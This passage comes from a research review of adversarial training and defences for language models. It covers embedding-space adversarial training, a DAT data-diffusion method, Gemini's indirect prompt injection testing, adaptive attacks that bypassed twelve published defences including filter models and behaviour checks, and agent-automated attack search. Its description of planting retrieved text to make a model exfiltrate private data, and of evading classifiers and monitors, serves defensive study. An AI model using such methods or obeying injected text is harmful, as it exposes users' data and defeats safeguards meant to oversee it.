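The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions. A larger ε makes the bound smaller, and Fu and Wang use this to explain why perturbing embeddings protects against perturbed inputs. The explanation is incomplete because the σᵢ depend on training and may change with ε.

The bound is also smaller when no σᵢ is very large or very small, so ER-CAT penalises their variance. The results in the table give mixed support for this. Vicuna and Mistral stayed much more useful with ER-CAT than with CAT, but Llama-3.1 became less useful. ER-CAT also weighted the adversarial loss at 0.1 rather than CAT's 0.5, which alone could explain a gain in usefulness. Changing the strength of the new penalty made little consistent difference.

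### Training on short attacks to resist long ones

Methods that search for actual text take longer to train when the attack string is longer. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, asked how long the strings used in training need to be. They studied the same kind of simplified transformer, with d-dimensional examples and an attacker who appends perturbed examples at the end. If training uses M_train of these and the attacker uses M_test, the error under attack is at most of the order of

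d + d²/N + N²·M_test²/M_train⁴

The last term stays the same if the attacker's string becomes four times longer and the training string twice as long, so training length needs to grow only as the square root of attack length.

Fu and colleagues trained five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on strings of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with strings of up to 120 tokens. Training on 20 tokens lowered the attack success rate by at least 30% in every setting and took 12 to 14 hours, compared with about 20 hours for 50 tokens. Attack success also correlated strongly with √M_test/M_train on all five models. These results are good evidence that training on short strings gives useful protection. The correlation is weak evidence for the square root itself, because any rule in which attack success rises with attack length and falls with training length would produce a positive correlation.

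The correlation was often absent for attacks the models had not been trained on. Against a jailbreak method that rewrites the whole request, training on 20-token adversarial suffixes reduced the success rate on Vicuna from 84% to 42%, but training on 50-token suffixes reduced it only to 55%. The theorem covers only attacks that append text to the request.

### Covering more of the language

Models trained with CAT can withstand an elaborate optimised attack but still fail against a simple rewording or translation. *MixAT* (2025) addresses this weakness by combining embedding perturbations with text attacks during training. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) instead attributed the weakness to the small number of training prompts, much as Schmidt and colleagues had suspected that CIFAR-10 was too small.

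Their remedy, DAT, also resembles the one that worked for images. A diffusion language model can fill in a missing prompt when given the reply. They used one to generate 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful replies, kept the 16 that worked best, and ran CAT on the result. They then tried five kinds of attack on 100 new harmful requests and counted a request as broken if any of them succeeded. To measure usefulness, they counted how many harmless requests with alarming wording the models answered:

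| Training | Llama3-8B: broken | Harmless answered | Qwen2.5-14B: broken | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 66.0% | 100% | 74.8% |
| CAT | 88% | 46.4% | 93% | 54.4% |
| MixAT | 77% | 45.6% | 75% | 38.8% |
| DAT | 36% | 46.4% | 18% | 46.4% |

DAT's lead on Llama3-8B comes almost entirely from one attack, which generates its prompts with the same technique that produced DAT's training data. None of the other four attacks succeeded on more than 13% of requests against CAT or 8% against DAT. The test requests came from a different benchmark, so DAT had learnt something general about such prompts, but the comparison still favours DAT. In a separate test, increasing the number of generated prompts per reply from one to 16 reduced the first attack's success rate from 54% to 22%, which supports the argument about data.

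Researchers still usually work with embeddings because searching for text attacks takes a lot of computation. Two papers from mid-2026, *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* and *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, start from this problem.

### Adaptive tests of defences

Google DeepMind has applied adaptive evaluation to Gemini, a commercial model. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of automated attacks that runs continuously against past, current and future versions of the model. The attacker plants text in data that the model will retrieve, without knowing the user's private information or exact request. The attack succeeds if the model makes a specific function call that sends the private information out, so a program can score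 the result.

Shi and colleagues found that many defences that did well on a fixed set of attacks failed after small changes to the attack. Models that were better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack, presumably because they also followed the attacker's instructions better. The team also trained Gemini 2.5 on adversarial data and reports that it became harder to attack without getting noticeably worse at other tasks. Fu and Wang, who fine-tuned small open models for at most about 20 minutes each, got much worse results. The Gemini result suggests that careful training can avoid much of the loss in performance on other tasks, although outsiders cannot repeat the experiment. Shi and colleagues do not consider the model robust, since nobody can list every possible attack, and they recommend further defences in the software around it.

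Nasr and colleagues, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each. Most of the defences had originally reported success rates near zero for the attacker:

| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% |
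| Training on collected attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96–100% |
| A separate filter model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% for PIGuard, over 90% for the others |
| A hidden check on the model's behaviour | MELON, Data Sentinel | 95% for MELON; Data Sentinel bypassed in every case |

The attackers used established search methods with large budgets, and checked every success by hand because automatic judges make mistakes. They compared the failure of the second group with that of early adversarial training on images, which also relied on weak or ready-made attacks. The twelve did not include CAT or its successors, which search for new attacks during training, so the study is not evidence against those methods.

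People were still better attackers than programs. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 entrants in a public competition together succeeded on every test. We can infer little about effort from this comparison, since it sets a single search against the combined results of many people. But it shows that a defence can withstand the best automated attack and still be weak, which rarely happened with images.

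Newer commercial models resist more attacks, but not all of them. For *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested three of Anthropic's models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, on 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. All three models resisted most attacks, and disguising a request in a fixed way almost never worked. Most successes came from attacks that adapt to the model's replies. Newer versions were not always more robust than the ones before them.

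### AI agents as evaluators

In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks could not be automated. AI agents that read papers and write code have begun to change this. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave agents the description and code of a published image defence and asked for a program that defeats it. Image defences suit this test because success is easy to check by running the classifier on the altered images and counting its errors.

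*AutoAdvExBench* drew on a search of more than 600,000 papers, which found 211 distinct defences with public code. The code from only 46 papers could be made to run, giving 51 implementations. For comparison, the benchmark also includes 24 defences rewritten as clean teaching exercises. In the paper's final version, the agents together broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real defences. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the newer Claude Opus 4 broke similar shares of the exercises (75% and 79%), but Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and Sonnet 3.5 only 13%. Testing only on tidy code would therefore have missed most of the improvement. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures probably understate what agents could do by late 2026.

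Agents can also design general attack algorithms. *Claudini* (2026) used an agent to improve attacks on language models, and the resulting algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The paper proposes such automated search as a minimum test for new defences. An agent can attack a defence for days and, unlike the defence's designers, has no stake in whether it holds. An agent's failure to break a defence is still weak evidence that the defence is safe, as the results with human attackers show.

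### Larger models and longer reasoning

In *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness*, Howe and colleagues (2024) studied models whose sizes differed by a factor of about a thousand. Size alone did not reliably make models more robust, but larger models gained more from adversarial training and coped better with attacks they had not been trained on. Attackers also did better when they used more computation. At the scales tested, they had the advantage, because they could offset additional adversarial training with a proportionally smaller increase in their own computation.

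Zaremba and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, had OpenAI's reasoning models reason for longer before answering. In many of their tests the attacker's success rate fell towards zero, although nobody had trained the models against those attacks. An attacker then needs more resources to succeed, but longer reasoning also makes every reply more expensive for the defender, including replies to honest users.

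The main exceptions were requests that the rules did not clearly allow or forbid. More reasoning helps a model apply a clear rule but does not resolve an ambiguous one. The approach therefore suits defence against prompt injection, where the user's instructions define the task, better than defence against jailbreaks that exploit disagreement about what is harmful. Attackers could also target the reasoning by getting the model to reason less or to reason unproductively.

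### The dispute over guarantees

None of these methods rules out a successful attack. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed seeking proofs about AI systems in general. The group included Christian Szegedy, who first reported adversarial examples in deep networks, and Clark Barrett, one of the designers of Reluplex. Their proposal combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that others can check. The guarantee would then concern harm in the world rather than whether a small change to an image's pixels alters its label.

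Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof covers only the symbols in the model. He argued that for the dangers that matter most, such as an engineered disease, nobody has a model of human biology accurate enough to prove anything useful, and nobody could measure the starting conditions it would need. Supporters reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, that many systems work in narrower settings, and that AI could do much of the modelling and proving.

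The last reply has become more plausible because an AI coding agent wrote the verifier that came second in the 2026 competition. That verifier, however, was given the properties it had to check. The competition's drone proofs are closer to what the proposal requires, but they still depend on a network's approximation of how the drone moves. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether people can write adequate world models and specifications, which faster verifiers do not resolve.

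According to Shi and colleagues, formal worst-case guarantees for language models are so far limited to small models in toy settings. Even small language models have tens of thousands of times as many parameters as the transformers in the verification competition.

Some narrower guarantees don't require analysing the network. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, start with any filter that labels prompts as harmful or harmless. To guard against up to 20 appended tokens, their program runs the filter on the full prompt and on the 20 shorter versions made by removing between 1 and 20 tokens from the end. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions. If an attacker appends up to 20 tokens to a request that the filter labels harmful, one of the versions is the original request, so the program always rejects the prompt.

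The guarantee does not cover rewording. Each extra version the filter checks also gives it another chance to reject a harmless prompt by mistake. Checking becomes impractical when the attacker has more freedom over where to insert tokens. If five extra tokens could be anywhere in a 100-token prompt, the filter would have to check about 75 million versions with five tokens removed.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system whose security guarantee comes from the software around the model. The system turns the user's request into a program before the model reads any untrusted data, then controls where each piece of data may go. A malicious email cannot add a step to that program, even if it manipulates the model that reads it. It can still make the model write a false summary, because the guarantee covers the system's actions, not the accuracy of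 its text.
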